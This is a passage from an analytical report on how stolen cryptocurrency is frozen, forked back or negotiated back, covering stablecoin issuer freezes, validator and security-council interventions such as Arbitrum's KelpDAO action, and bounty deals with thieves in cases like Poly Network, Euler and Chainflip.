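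Only a fifth of what the thieves took was in a dollar token that its issuer could freeze. Blockworks Research counts $60.4 million in USDC. The largest item, $155.6 million, was JLP, a token that represents a share in a pool of other assets. The thieves then sold much of the rest for USDC, which made it easier to freeze, and sent about $232 million to Ethereum over six hours in more than 100 transactions. The Defiant's *Should Circle Have Frozen the Drift Exploit Funds?* reports these figures. About four fifths of the stolen value therefore passed through a token that Circle could block and a bridge that Circle runs.

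The theft took place on a working day in the United States. According to Rekt, a newsletter about cryptocurrency thefts, one observer contacted Circle minutes before posting the first public alarm and asked for someone to respond "asap". Drift confirmed that something was wrong almost an hour after the public alarm. A researcher quoted by Unchained found that the thieves held USDC in several wallets for one to three hours before converting it.

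Circle let nearly all of the stolen USDC cross its bridge. By the time Drift published its recovery plan, three transfers totaling about $3.36 million, or 1.4% of the USDC that crossed, were frozen. Drift was still seeking a seizure warrant so that Circle could burn the frozen tokens and issue new ones, and it had no date for a result. A second bridge, Wormhole, had delayed two transfers of other tokens, but only until late July.

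ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of cryptocurrency thefts, wrote that Circle had six hours to act, as quoted in The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover*. ZachXBT also listed 15 cases since 2022, involving more than $420 million, in which Circle allegedly did too little, according to Gizmodo (2026). Allaire answered that Circle freezes wallets when law enforcement or the courts direct it to. Victims of the theft filed a class action.

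Circle probably could not have saved the full $232 million. After the first blocked transfer, the thieves would probably have switched to SOL, Solana's native currency, which has no issuer, and looked for another bridge. But the conversions took hours, and a freeze in the first hour or two would have caught whatever USDC they held then. Circle had the technical means to act that quickly. After the Binance theft in October 2026, it froze $823 million within 40 minutes of the main sweep, in coordination with law enforcement, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026).

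Once the money reached Ethereum, the thieves used it to buy ether, which no issuer can freeze. According to index.vn, four wallets held about 130,259 ETH, then worth $293 million, when Drift published its plan. Exchanges had flagged the wallets, but flagging does not block transfers. ThreatCluster's *Drift Protocol Hack* (2026) reports that one wallet sent 23,095 ETH, worth $44.4 million, to Tornado Cash on July 25. That would leave about 107,000 ETH in the thieves' wallets if they have moved no more since.

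Drift's customers have been offered compensation from new money rather than the stolen funds. Kubinec (2026) reported that Tether put up $127.5 million in loans and grants and that partners were to add $20 million. Each customer receives recovery tokens, which are claims on the pool. Even at its maximum, the pool covers half of the $295 million that BlockSec gives as the customers' revised losses. BlockSec presents the package as an example of burning and reissuing at scale, but Tether had no stolen USDT to burn. Drift agreed to use USDT in place of USDC when it reopened, so Tether gained a customer that Circle had lost through its caution.

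### Late freezes and tokens out of reach

Drift is an extreme case of a common problem. Bitquery reconstructed the balance that every blocked USDT address held when it was frozen and compared it with what the address had received. It grouped the addresses by how long Tether took to act after the first money arrived. The study covers Tron as well as Ethereum because most USDT now moves on Tron, a blockchain with very low fees.

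| Time from first deposit to freeze | Already gone, Ethereum | Already gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

Tether's speed doesn't explain all of this pattern, because an address in use for a year has had more time to spend money for ordinary reasons, and Bitquery acknowledges that its figures include such spending. The first row is more informative, because even there a large part of the money had left. About four freezes in five come more than a week after the first deposit, and thieves typically move stolen funds within minutes. An issuer can therefore help a theft victim only if someone reports the right address almost immediately.

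Tether freezes funds much more reliably when a government gives it a list of addresses. Bitquery found that Tether had blocked all 180 USDT addresses that the US sanctions office had published for Ethereum and Tron. Other freezes take longer mostly because someone must first identify the addresses.

The issuer's power also depends on which version of the token the thief holds. Other blockchains may issue their own tokens backed by USDC, and Circle's published specification for these tokens gives the administrative functions to the team behind the blockchain. Circle can block the USDC that backs the tokens, but that would affect everyone who holds them, including the thief's victims. To freeze only the thief's tokens, Circle has to persuade that team to act, much as a bank has to persuade another bank in a recall.

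### What issuers have frozen and returned

In April 2026, Tether's published total of frozen funds was $4.4 billion, including $2.1 billion from cases with US authorities, according to yyctrader's *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*. Tether later told ICIJ that it had helped freeze about $4.7 billion connected to illicit activity and had reissued $1.1 billion. Bitquery's count up to August is higher, at $5.85 billion frozen and $1.43 billion burned, partly because it includes about $750 million at addresses that Tether later unblocked.

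| | Tether | Circle, before the Binance theft |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | $4.7 billion by its own count, $5.85 billion by Bitquery's | At least $119 million, cited by ICIJ |
| Burned at blocked addresses | $1.43 billion, by Bitquery's count | None, since the contract doesn't allow it |
| Reissued | $1.1 billion, by its own count | No published total |

By Tether's own figures, it has reissued 23 cents for each dollar frozen. This ratio does not measure recovery, because Tether sends many of the new tokens to law enforcement, where they count as seized until a court or agency passes them on. Tether does not publish how much has reached victims. Some frozen money never belonged to a theft victim. In 2026, for example, Tether froze at least $475 million that the US government tied to Iran's central bank and Revolutionary Guards.

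The ratio of burned to frozen tokens in a single year is no better a guide. Tether froze $1.26 billion in 2025 and burned $698 million, but BlockSec warns that some of the burned tokens had been frozen in 2023 and 2024.

### Mistakes, politics and appeals

Circle insists on legal orders before freezing funds, but it still made a serious mistake days before the Drift theft. Acting on a sealed civil case in a New York federal court, it froze 16 wallets that businesses used for daily operations. One was the contract of a blockchain bridge, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*. AMLBot, which screens cryptocurrency transactions, argues that a manual check by the investigators, Circle or the court would have caught the mistake. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny* faulted Circle for blocking legitimate businesses and then letting the money stolen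 from Drift pass.

Tether has unblocked 1,303 of the 11,045 addresses it had frozen by August 2026, or about 12%. Bitquery calls the holders false positives because investigators and data providers had flagged only four of the unblocked addresses as illicit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since they had flagged only around 5% of the addresses that remain frozen. Still, Tether itself chose to unblock these holders, after a median wait of 386 days on Ethereum and 49 on Tron. Circle has reversed 27.6% of its freezes on Ethereum, compared with Tether's 11.3%. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* puts Tether's reversals at 3.6% of all blocked addresses, but according to BlockSec that figure covers only addresses added in 2025 and removed by the end of that year.

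Tether does not publish its reasons for each freeze, so holders have little information about why their tokens were frozen. In January 2026 it froze $182 million, which *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) links to Venezuela's state oil company. BlockSec attributes what appears to be the same freeze to a US campaign against Iran, and adds that the details remain largely undisclosed. If specialists cannot agree on which government a freeze was aimed at, outsiders cannot judge whether it was political. Tether says it works with the authorities, and has cited more than 310 law enforcement agencies in 64 countries. That makes its freezes less arbitrary, but offers little reassurance to holders who fear one of those governments.

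Circle promises more openness, with a policy that commits it to publishing the blocked addresses, the amounts frozen and the reserves set aside for them. Its holders can also appeal to a court or agency, because the GENIUS Act requires lawful orders to be open to review. But a holder whom Tether blocks at its own discretion has no order to contest, and Bitquery found no published appeal procedure at Tether.

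## Forks, validator freezes and emergency councils

The Drift thieves bought ether because it has no issuer who could freeze it. The people who run a blockchain can still override its records if enough of them agree, and the number who must agree largely determines how fast they can act. A hard fork is the slowest method because nearly everyone who runs the network has to install new software. Validators can act within hours by refusing the thief's transactions. On some layer-2 networks, a council of about a dozen people can change the network's contracts and move the money in a single transaction.

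### The DAO and the fork of 2016

Ethereum's users have taken back stolen ether by hard fork only once, after a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. Its name stands for "decentralized autonomous organization", which now means any group that makes decisions by votes of its token holders. In the spring of 2016 investors put about 12 million ether into the fund. On June 17 a thief began to exploit an error in the procedure for leaving it. The contract paid departing members before it reduced their balances, so the thief could request the same payment many times before the first payment finished. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) puts the loss at about 3.6 million ether, then worth $50 to $60 million.

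The thief could not spend the ether yet, because members who left had to move their share into a new fund with the same rules, which locked it there for several weeks. Volunteers used the time to drain most of the remaining ether through the same flaw before other thieves could.

Developers first proposed a milder remedy than a hard fork. Miners, who then did the work that validators do now, would refuse any transaction that took ether out of the thief's fund. Shortly before the change was due to take effect, researchers found a flaw in it. A miner cannot tell what a transaction will do without running it, so an attacker could have flooded the network with transactions that required heavy computation and touched the blocked fund only at the end. Miners would have done the computation, rejected the transactions and collected no fees.

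The remaining option was a hard fork. On July 20, 33 days after the theft, new software moved about 12 million ether from The DAO and its offshoots into a refund contract. Investors could exchange every 100 tokens for one ether, the price most of them had paid. Because the fork returned the stolen ether itself, nobody had to compensate the victims from other money.

Holders of more than 85% of the ether counted in an informal vote favored the fork, but the vote covered only about 5% of all ether. Some of the dissenters kept running the old software, and the network split into two chains. On the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, the thief still had the coins. Anyone who had held ether before the split held coins on both chains, and a transfer signed for one was also valid on the other. Customers who withdrew ether from an exchange could therefore copy the exchange's signed transfer to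 the other chain and collect Classic coins as well. Some exchanges lost money this way.

Travers Smith notes that Ethereum Classic never gained a following comparable to Ethereum's. A split today would be more disruptive, even if one chain again won easily. Every USDC and USDT token on Ethereum would exist on both chains, but Circle and Tether could redeem them on only one, so two companies would have a large say in which chain survived.

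### Parity and Bybit

Since 2016, Ethereum's developers have turned down rescues of much larger sums. In November 2017 a user took control of a shared program, apparently by accident, and deleted it. The 587 wallets that depended on it ran on Parity Technologies software and held about 514,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million. The ether is still there, but nobody can move it.

A proposal in April 2018 would have restored the deleted program. This case was easier than The DAO in one respect, because there was no thief and no one else's balance would have changed. But when ether holders voted on the proposal, 55% of the ether was against and 39% in favor, and the developers never adopted it. Opponents feared another split. They also asked why these owners deserved a rescue when people who had lost smaller sums through other mistakes got none. The largest frozen wallet belonged to a project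 led by Gavin Wood, who co-founded both Parity and Ethereum, so a rescue would have looked like a favor to an insider.

Some also worried about the law. Earlier in 2018, developers had discussed a standard procedure for restoring lost funds. Yoichi Hirai, an editor who processed such proposals, resigned because approving it might have broken Japanese law.

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, most of it in ether. Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, asked Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin whether he would support rolling the chain back. A rollback would have discarded every block since the theft, a much more drastic step than the 2016 fork. Tim Beiko, who coordinates Ethereum's core developers, explained why they would not do it. The DAO's ether had sat in one place for a month, so the 2016 fork could move it without touching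 other people's transactions, but Bybit's thieves began to spread theirs at once.

Suppose that an hour after the theft, an unrelated customer sends 100 dollars' worth of ether to an exchange, sells it and withdraws the dollars to a bank. Rolling back the chain to before the theft would return the ether to the customer but would not reverse the bank payment, so the exchange would lose 100 dollars. Every bridge and merchant that had paid out against a deposit made after the theft would lose money in the same way.

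Developers could instead have written a fork that moved only the thieves' balances. But the thieves exchanged most of the ether for bitcoin within about ten days, and the 2016 fork took 33 days even with strong support, so a rescue would probably have failed. The Parity case is therefore better evidence that Ethereum's developers object to rescues in principle, since restoring the program was technically simple. Bybit covered its loss with loans and purchases of ether, and offered a reward to people who helped trace the stolen funds.

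### Validators that refuse transactions

Refusing transactions is quicker than a fork because validators do not have to agree on new balances. The number of validators that must refuse depends on the network's design.

On Ethereum, a few dissenters are enough to defeat a freeze. If 90% of validators leave the thief's transaction out of their own blocks but accept blocks from the other 10%, the chance that the thief is still waiting after n blocks is 0.9ⁿ. The average wait is ten blocks, or two minutes. If 99% refuse, it is 100 blocks, or 20 minutes. To stop the thief for good, validators must also vote against any block that contains the transaction. If between a third and half of validators do this, the network will probably stop finalizing blocks for everyone.

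On Sui, a newer blockchain, a transaction needs the approval of validators who hold more than two thirds of the deposits, so validators with slightly over a third can block it. Transactions also list in advance the accounts and assets they will use, so validators can reject a thief's transaction without running it. This avoids the problem that defeated the first plan to rescue The DAO's money.

On May 22, 2025, Sui's validators froze about $162 million in stolen funds by ignoring transactions from the thief's two addresses. The thief had taken about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the network, by exploiting an arithmetic error that let a tiny deposit count as an enormous one. The thief moved about $60 million to Ethereum through a bridge before the freeze.

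Returning the money required a change to the network's rules. An upgrade let a recovery address sign two specified transactions as if it were the thief. Validators voted in proportion to their deposits, and those holding 90.9% of the total were in favor. The Sui Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the network, abstained. The money went to a wallet under the joint control of Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec. Cetus recovered about 73% of the stolen funds and made up part of the rest from its reserves and a $30 million loan from the foundation. It reopened on June 8, 17 days after the theft, with most of its pools holding between 85% and 99% of their former value.

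Validators halted BNB Chain, the network associated with Binance, for about eight hours in October 2022. A thief had forged a proof that made a bridge release 2 million BNB, the network's currency, worth about $570 million. The network had only 26 active validators, so its developers could ask them all to stop. The halt also blocked everyone else's payments. The thief had already moved roughly $100 million to other blockchains. When the validators restarted, their software rejected transactions from the thief's addresses, which kept more than $400 million from leaving. No customer had owned these new coins, so stopping them prevented a loss and there was nobody to return them to.

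In November 2025 a thief used a rounding error to take more than $100 million from the exchange Balancer on several networks. Most of it was on Ethereum, where nobody attempted a fork, but some smaller networks acted. Berachain's validators halted their network, where an exchange had copied Balancer's code, and adopted an emergency hard fork. About $12.8 million had been taken there. Its holder, who ran automated trading software and claimed to have acted to protect the money, returned it. Gnosis Chain's validators first blocked the thief's address. On December 22, seven weeks after the theft, they adopted a hard fork that moved about $9.4 million out of the thief's reach.

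Validators can also decide to let stolen money through. The thieves who robbed Bybit swapped much of the stolen ether for bitcoin on THORChain, a network for trading between blockchains. In February 2025 three of its validators voted to halt ether trading, but others reversed the halt within minutes, and the network kept earning fees from the swaps.

### The KelpDAO theft

Recovering stolen funds on Arbitrum requires far fewer people to agree, because its main contracts sit on Ethereum and a council can replace them. The council used this power to take back stolen ether after a theft from KelpDAO on April 18, 2026.

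KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether deposited to help secure blockchains and related services. Owners can trade the token or borrow against it while the ether stays locked. KelpDAO's bridge used LayerZero, a messaging service in which independent verifiers confirm that a message from another blockchain is genuine. The bridge required only one verifier. According to Travers Smith, the attackers got that verifier to confirm a fake message and obtained 116,500 rsETH, roughly 18% of the supply, worth about $292 million. KelpDAO and LayerZero blamed each other for the single verifier. ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) reports that KelpDAO said this was LayerZero's default setting.

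Selling that much rsETH would have crashed its price. Instead, the thieves pledged it as collateral on Aave and other lending services and borrowed about $236 million in ether. People who had lent ether through these services now had loans backed by worthless or doubtful collateral. LlamaRisk, a firm that manages risk for Aave, estimated Aave's shortfall at $123.7 million if all rsETH holders shared the loss, and at $230.1 million if it fell only on rsETH on layer-2 networks. Deposits at Aave fell by more than $6 billion as large customers withdrew, according to figures ForkLog cites.

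About 30,766 of the ether, worth $71 million, ended up at an address on Arbitrum. The Arbitrum DAO, whose members hold the network's tokens, elects a security council of 12 people for emergencies. Nine of their signatures are enough to change the network's core contracts immediately.

One of these contracts, the Inbox, lets users send transactions to Arbitrum through Ethereum. It normally labels each transaction with the sender's true address. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council got around this in one indivisible operation. The council replaced the Inbox with a version that could also label a transaction with someone else's address, used it to send a transaction that appeared to come from the thief, and then restored the original contract. The transaction moved all the ether to an address that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could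 unlock. Arbitrum stayed online throughout and processed the transaction like any other.

Arbitrum's announcement dates the operation to 11:26 pm on April 21, New York time. That seems to be a day late, because Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) records the transfer as complete by 3:35 am UTC on April 21, which was 11:35 pm on April 20 in New York. BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH* (2026) also gives the evening of April 20.

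Executing the freeze took seconds, but preparing it and deciding to go ahead took about two days. Council member Griff Green described "countless hours" of technical, practical, ethical and political debate. The freeze worked only because the thieves, unusually, did not move the money during those two days. The council still froze only 24% of the $292 million.

### Who owns the frozen ether?

Releasing the ether took much longer. On April 25, Aave Labs, which develops Aave, joined KelpDAO and others in proposing that Arbitrum give the ether to a recovery effort for rsETH holders. About 90.5% of the votes in a preliminary poll supported this (ForkLog, 2026). The binding process still required a three-day delay and then 14 to 16 days of voting, among other steps (Bankless, *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order*).

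Another group of victims claimed the money first. LayerZero had attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group, and on May 1, lawyers for families with unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice on the Arbitrum DAO. Unchained reports that the judgments total more than $877 million before interest. The plaintiffs include relatives of a man killed by North Korea; the relatives won more than $300 million in 2015. The DAO has no office, so the court let the families' lawyer, Charlie Gerstein, serve it by other means, and he posted the notice in the DAO's online forum (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*).

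The families' lawyers argue that the frozen ether is North Korean property, so creditors of North Korea can collect it. Aave's US company asked the court to cancel the notice, arguing that nobody had proved who committed the theft and that a thief does not own stolen goods anyway. Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, compared the case to a bystander recovering diamonds from a jewelry store robber, according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze*.

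The comparison is persuasive for the rsETH but less so for the ether, which the thieves borrowed against bad collateral. Common law often distinguishes a thief, who gets no title to the goods, from a fraudster, who may get a title that the victim can cancel. If a court treated the loans as fraud, the families would have a stronger argument. The lenders would still have a strong claim, because they supplied the ether and never got it back.

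On May 8, Judge Margaret Garnett modified the notice so that the DAO could vote to send the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave's US company, where the restraint would still apply. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), the amended proposal of May 11, told voters that taking part would not violate the notice and that Aave could not use the ether until the court allowed it. The judge did not decide whether the recovery effort would eventually receive the ether. Further briefs were due on May 22, and the court was expected to return to the case around June 5, according to The Cryptonomist (2026). That article, dated May 14, also says that the ether had already reached Aave's wallet, but the vote had to last at least 14 days and could not have finished by then.

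By mid-May, none of the $71 million had reached anyone who lost money. The council had taken the ether from the thieves, and the families' lawyers could pursue it only because identifiable people now had the power to hand it over.

### Who paid instead

Aave's governance recovered some of the collateral with an override of its own. Aave's contracts let others take a borrower's collateral when its price falls too low to cover the loan. On May 6, the Aave DAO temporarily changed the price that its contracts used for rsETH, so that the thieves' loans appeared short of collateral. It then seized the rsETH they had pledged and restored the price. Aave Labs reported that this did not affect other users. The seizure did not recover the ether that the thieves had borrowed.

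Most of the rest came from DeFi United, a relief fund that companies and projects in the industry set up to restore the ether behind rsETH. Goverland (2026), a site that publishes governance proposals, estimated that the fund had to fill a gap of about 75,081 ether, or 60% of the theft, worth about $174 million at the price when the council acted. This was the gap that would remain if the frozen ether and the seized collateral were returned.

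| Contributor | Amount in ether | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Consensys and its founder, Joseph Lubin | 30,000 | Contribution |
| Mantle, another layer-2 network | 30,000 | Loan |
| Aave DAO | About 25,000 | Donation |
| LayerZero | 5,000 | Contribution |

The figures come from The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* and Travers Smith. In early May, ForkLog put the fund's total at more than $320 million and named Arbitrum as the largest contributor, with 30,766 ether. This was the frozen ether, which Arbitrum did not own and the fund had not yet received. Without it, the total was about $250 million.

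The plan was to restore rsETH to its full value by adding ether to its backing, not to pay holders directly, and this was still under way in mid-May. Because a court was holding the frozen ether, the organizers also expected to borrow replacement funds so that Aave's users would not have to wait for the judge. Most of the money to make these holders and lenders whole was to come from companies and token holders who had not caused the theft, though LayerZero is arguably an exception.

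The KelpDAO freeze took longer than the ones on BNB Chain, Sui and Berachain but far less time than the 2016 fork, and no funds had been returned within a month.

| Case | Taken | Stopped | Time to stop | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | $50–60 million | All | 33 days | All, through the refund contract |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | About $570 million | More than $400 million | Hours | No owners to repay |
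| Cetus, 2025 | About $223 million | About $162 million | Hours | About $162 million |
| Berachain, 2025 | About $12.8 million | All | Hours | All |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | About $292 million | About $71 million | 2 days | None by mid-May 2026 |

The DAO's investors did well despite the long wait because the fund's own rules kept the thief from withdrawing the money. Where thieves could move funds off the network, the amount frozen depended on how much was still there when validators or the council acted. Returning the funds required a further decision, which came quickly on Sui because one exchange had lost the money and nobody else had claimed it in court.

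### Rescue and confiscation

Many users objected that a network is not decentralized if 12 people can take ether from an address without its key. Robby Greenfield, writing on Arbitrum's forum, praised the rescue but pointed out that the temporary function could impersonate any address, not only the thief's. The contracts do not limit the council to returning stolen property, so nine signatures could also authorize taking a political dissident's savings.

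In reply, the council and its supporters defended how it had used the power. Nine of the 12 members supported the action after long debate. Law enforcement had given them input on the thief's identity, and they left other users' balances alone. The council moved the money to an address that it does not control by ordinary means, and token holders were to decide what to do with it. Green, who had helped to drain The DAO in 2016 to protect its investors, argued that doing nothing would have let evil triumph.

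These are good reasons to trust this decision, but they answer the objection less well, because no rule required the council to do most of these things. Forum members who supported the freeze also noticed this, and asked the council to publish the conditions for acting, who may request it and what it must disclose afterwards. One commenter praised the council for acting within a narrow scope, but the council had chosen that scope itself. The issue soon came up again when the council froze funds in the same way after the Binance theft in October 2026, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

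So far, the known targets have been the proceeds of large, public thefts, and there is no sign that the council has abused its power. Mistakes are a more immediate worry. Travers Smith warns that investigators may trace stolen money to an innocent person's address, and that this person might then have a claim against whoever received the money and perhaps against the governing bodies. Circle's freeze of 16 business wallets shows that such mistakes happen even when a court is involved. Circle can unblock an address with one transaction, but an innocent holder whose ether the Arbitrum council had moved would need another emergency action or a vote lasting weeks to get it back.

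Governments and courts may also direct how this power is used. After thieves took about $320 million from the Wormhole bridge in 2022, some of the money went into Oasis, a service for managing loans. The English High Court later ordered the company behind Oasis to use a weakness in its software to take the assets back without the thief's key. In *Tulip Trading*, a claimant argued that Bitcoin's developers had a duty to help owners of lost or stolen coins, and in 2023 the Court of Appeal found the argument serious enough to go to trial. Travers Smith reads such claims as depending on how much control people really have over a network. A council that can move anyone's ether in one transaction has far more control than Bitcoin's developers, so it will find it harder to argue in court that it cannot comply.

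Thieves could also target this power. Nine of 12 keys are much harder to obtain than the two of five that were enough at Drift, but anyone who got them could replace Arbitrum's contracts and take far more than $71 million. The KelpDAO rescue was possible because the council can act at once, without a waiting period. If thieves stole the keys, users would therefore have no time to withdraw their money.

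## Negotiated returns and bounties

When no issuer, validator or council can move the stolen coins, only the thief can send them back. Many victims therefore offer a *bounty*, a share of the stolen funds that the thief may keep in exchange for returning the rest.

### How the talks run

The victim seldom knows the thief's name but can see which address holds the money. A transaction on Ethereum can carry text, so the victim sends that address a message, which anyone can read. The thief can reply from the same address, which proves that the reply comes from whoever controls the money. Either side can also encrypt its messages.

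Victims' opening offers hardly vary. In 2022 the trading firm Wintermute, which had lost about $160 million, offered its thief 10% and set a deadline, after which it would go to the authorities. If the thief accepted, Wintermute would treat the theft as a "white-hat event", meaning the work of a hacker who looks for flaws in order to get them fixed, according to The Block's *Market maker Wintermute tells hacker to return funds or face legal action*. The thief did not take the offer and kept the money.

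CoinDesk's *Curve Offers Hackers 10% Bounty in Exchange for Return of Crypto* (2023) reports that the exchange Curve and two other victims offered the thief 10% of the stolen funds for returning the rest, with "no risk of law enforcement issues". If the thief did not return the funds by the deadline, the 10% would go to anyone who helped catch the thief.

Attackers sometimes make the first contact. On September 6, 2026, attackers took about 4,000 bitcoin, worth $319 million, from Liquid, a network that issues tokens backed by bitcoin in a shared reserve. A software flaw let them create unbacked tokens and redeem them for real bitcoin. TRM Labs' *2026's Biggest Hack To Date* (2026) puts the time from creation to payout at 36 minutes. Hours later, the attackers attached a note to a Bitcoin transaction, describing themselves as white hats and asking for contact.

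Bitcoin Magazine's *Liquid Gets 3,400 BTC Back After On-Chain Talks* reports that the attackers asked whether they could return "most" of the money, then told Blockstream, the company behind Liquid, to fix the flaw first. Blockstream replied "Yes, thank you", and hours later wrote that it was safe to return the funds. On September 7 the attackers sent back 3,400 bitcoin and kept 598.5, about 15%. Neither side had publicly named a figure for the bounty, and more encrypted messages followed the return.

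### The thief's choice

A thief who cares only about the outcome compares two sums. Let S be the stolen value, b the share offered as a bounty, and k the share the thief expects to keep after laundering, which means hiding where the money came from. Laundering is expensive, because middlemen take a cut and exchanges freeze some of the coins. Let C be the cost of punishment to the thief, in dollars, and let p and r be the chances of punishment if the thief keeps the money or returns it. Returning pays when

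bS + (p − r)C > kS

The left side is the bounty plus the fall in expected punishment, and the right side is the laundered money.

Suppose a thief has taken $40 million and the victim offers a 10% bounty, or $4 million, for its return. The thief expects to keep 40%, or $16 million, after laundering, and considers prison as bad as losing $50 million. If returning the money cuts the chance of prison from 40% to 10%, the lower risk is worth $15 million to the thief. Together with the bounty, that makes returning the money worth $19 million, compared with $16 million for keeping it, so the thief returns it.

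A thief who has hidden better might put the chance of punishment at 15% for keeping the money and 5% for returning it. That reduction is worth only $5 million to the thief, and adding the ordinary 10% bounty brings the total to $9 million, which is too little. The victim would have to offer a bounty of more than $11 million, or 27.5% of the stolen funds. Alternatively, the victim could pay investigators. If their work raised the chance of punishment for keeping the money from 15% to 30%, the total would rise to $16.5 million and the 10% bounty would be just enough.

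The victim also has to make the offer, and make the threat believable, before the thief launders the money. After laundering, the thief in the example has only $16 million left and can no longer return the $36 million that the victim wants.

### Poly Network, Euler and GMX

The largest negotiated return cost the victim nothing. In August 2021 a thief took $611 million from the bridge Poly Network. Tether froze about $33 million of it, and the security firm SlowMist said it had found the thief's email and IP addresses. The thief began to return the money the next day. Poly Network offered a $500,000 bounty, less than a tenth of a percent of the amount stolen, and the thief said they would not claim it, according to Fortune (2021). Forkast reports that Poly Network paid the bounty anyway and the thief returned it.

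The last $141 million sat in a shared wallet that Poly Network could not open without the thief's key. The thief published the key on August 23, and Poly Network said it had recovered all user assets, as DIGIT reported. The bounty played no part in the return. Blockworks' *Poly Network Hacker Returns $600 Million, Offered $500,000 Bug Bounty* describes a debate over whether the thief was a white hat all along or had found such a large sum too hard to launder. The inequality fits the second explanation, because a low k makes even a tiny bounty sufficient, but it doesn't rule out the first.

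Euler, a lending service on Ethereum, lost about $200 million in March 2023. The Defiant's *Euler Hacker Was ‘Just a Regular Guy’* lists nearly $136 million of it in a token representing deposited ether and $34 million in USDC. Euler offered the thief the usual 10% bounty, then promised $1 million for information leading to the thief's arrest. The thief, who signed messages as "Jacob", had already sent about 1,000 ether to the mixer Tornado Cash.

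An address linked to North Korean hackers sent Jacob an encrypted message, and Euler's developers warned that opening it could expose Jacob's keys. Euler and Jacob now had a common interest in keeping the money away from a third party.

Jacob returned the funds in stages and apologized for having "messed with others' money, others' jobs, others' lives" (Blockworks, *Euler Exploiter Says ‘Sorry,’ Returns Stolen $177M*). Morrison Foerster (2023), Euler's law firm, says nearly $200 million came back within three weeks. Euler puts the recovery at $240 million, mainly because ether rose in price. The higher figure does not mean that victims got back more coins than they lost.

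The quickest of these deals followed the theft of about $42 million from the exchange GMX in July 2025. GMX offered to let the thief keep 10% if they returned the rest within 48 hours, and the thief accepted in a message on the blockchain. Within days the thief returned about $40 million and kept about $5 million. The two sums exceed the loss because the thief had bought ether, which then rose in price.

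### Nomad and Mango Markets

In August 2022, a faulty update to Nomad, another bridge, let anyone withdraw money by copying an earlier successful transaction and replacing the recipient's address with their own. Hundreds of people emptied the bridge of about $190 million. Nomad offered to let them keep 10% if they returned the rest, and recovered about $37 million, or 19% of the loss. Some of those who returned money were white hats who had taken it to protect it.

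US prosecutors later accused one man of starting the theft. They say he contacted Nomad's technical chief within days, apologized, returned about $162,000 and asked for a $500,000 reward, then stopped replying. Israeli police arrested him in 2025 at the request of the US.

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of the token issued by Mango Markets, an exchange on Solana. He borrowed more than $110 million against his inflated holdings and left the exchange with worthless collateral. He then proposed a settlement to the token holders who governed Mango and voted for it with the tokens he had taken. That proposal failed, but a second one passed. Under it, Eisenberg returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million, and the token holders agreed not to seek a criminal investigation.

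Federal agents arrested Eisenberg that December anyway. A month later Mango Labs sued him for the $47 million, arguing that the exchange had agreed to the settlement under duress. In April 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation. In May 2025 the trial judge threw out the verdict because prosecutors had brought two of the charges in the wrong district and had not proved the false statement that the third required. The settlement played no part in that decision, and it had not prevented the prosecution or the lawsuit.

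### KyberSwap and Chainflip

KyberSwap, an exchange that ran on several blockchains, lost about $48 million in November 2023 and offered the thief 10% to return the rest. The thief first postponed talks, then demanded complete control of the company behind the exchange, under a plan that would have returned about half of users' losses. The company refused and compensated users from its own treasury. It also recovered about $4.7 million from the operators of automated trading programs that had copied the attack, who accepted the same 10% offer.

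In 2025 US prosecutors charged a 22-year-old Canadian with the theft and with attempted extortion. They allege that the accused also agreed to pay about $80,000 to an undercover agent posing as a software developer, for help releasing coins that a bridge had frozen. If so, the thief was having trouble laundering the funds and would have done better to accept the offer.

Chainflip, a service for swapping coins between blockchains, made its offer too late for much of the money. On November 21, 2026, an attacker took about $12.6 million from two of its vaults after stealing enough pieces of the signing keys to authorize the payments. According to Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), the attacker emptied the Ethereum vault at 07:10 UTC, swapped the stablecoins for ether and had put 2,909 ether into Tornado Cash by 07:19. A team member first raised the alarm at 07:41. White points out that the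 swap put the money beyond the reach of the stablecoin issuers.

Chainflip asked the attacker to return 90% of the stolen funds, promising to treat the return as a white-hat recovery and withdraw its complaints to law enforcement (Whale Alert, *Chainflip confirms $12M vault hack and offers attacker 10% bounty*, 2026). The deadline, 18:38 UTC on November 23, passed with no return announced (Stone, *Chainflip Hack*, 2026). Four days later, Chainflip was still working out which users had lost money and how much (EconoTimes, *Chainflip Quantifies $12.6 Million Vault Theft, Treatment Terms Unpublished*, 2026).

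The ether in the mixer was worth almost two fifths of the stolen funds. To return 90%, the thief would have to give up all the bitcoin and withdraw most of the ether from the mixer. Chainflip might have done better to offer terms for the bitcoin alone.

| Case | Taken | Returned | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poly Network, 2021 | $611 million | All user assets | 100% |
| Euler, 2023 | About $200 million | Nearly all | Nearly 100% |
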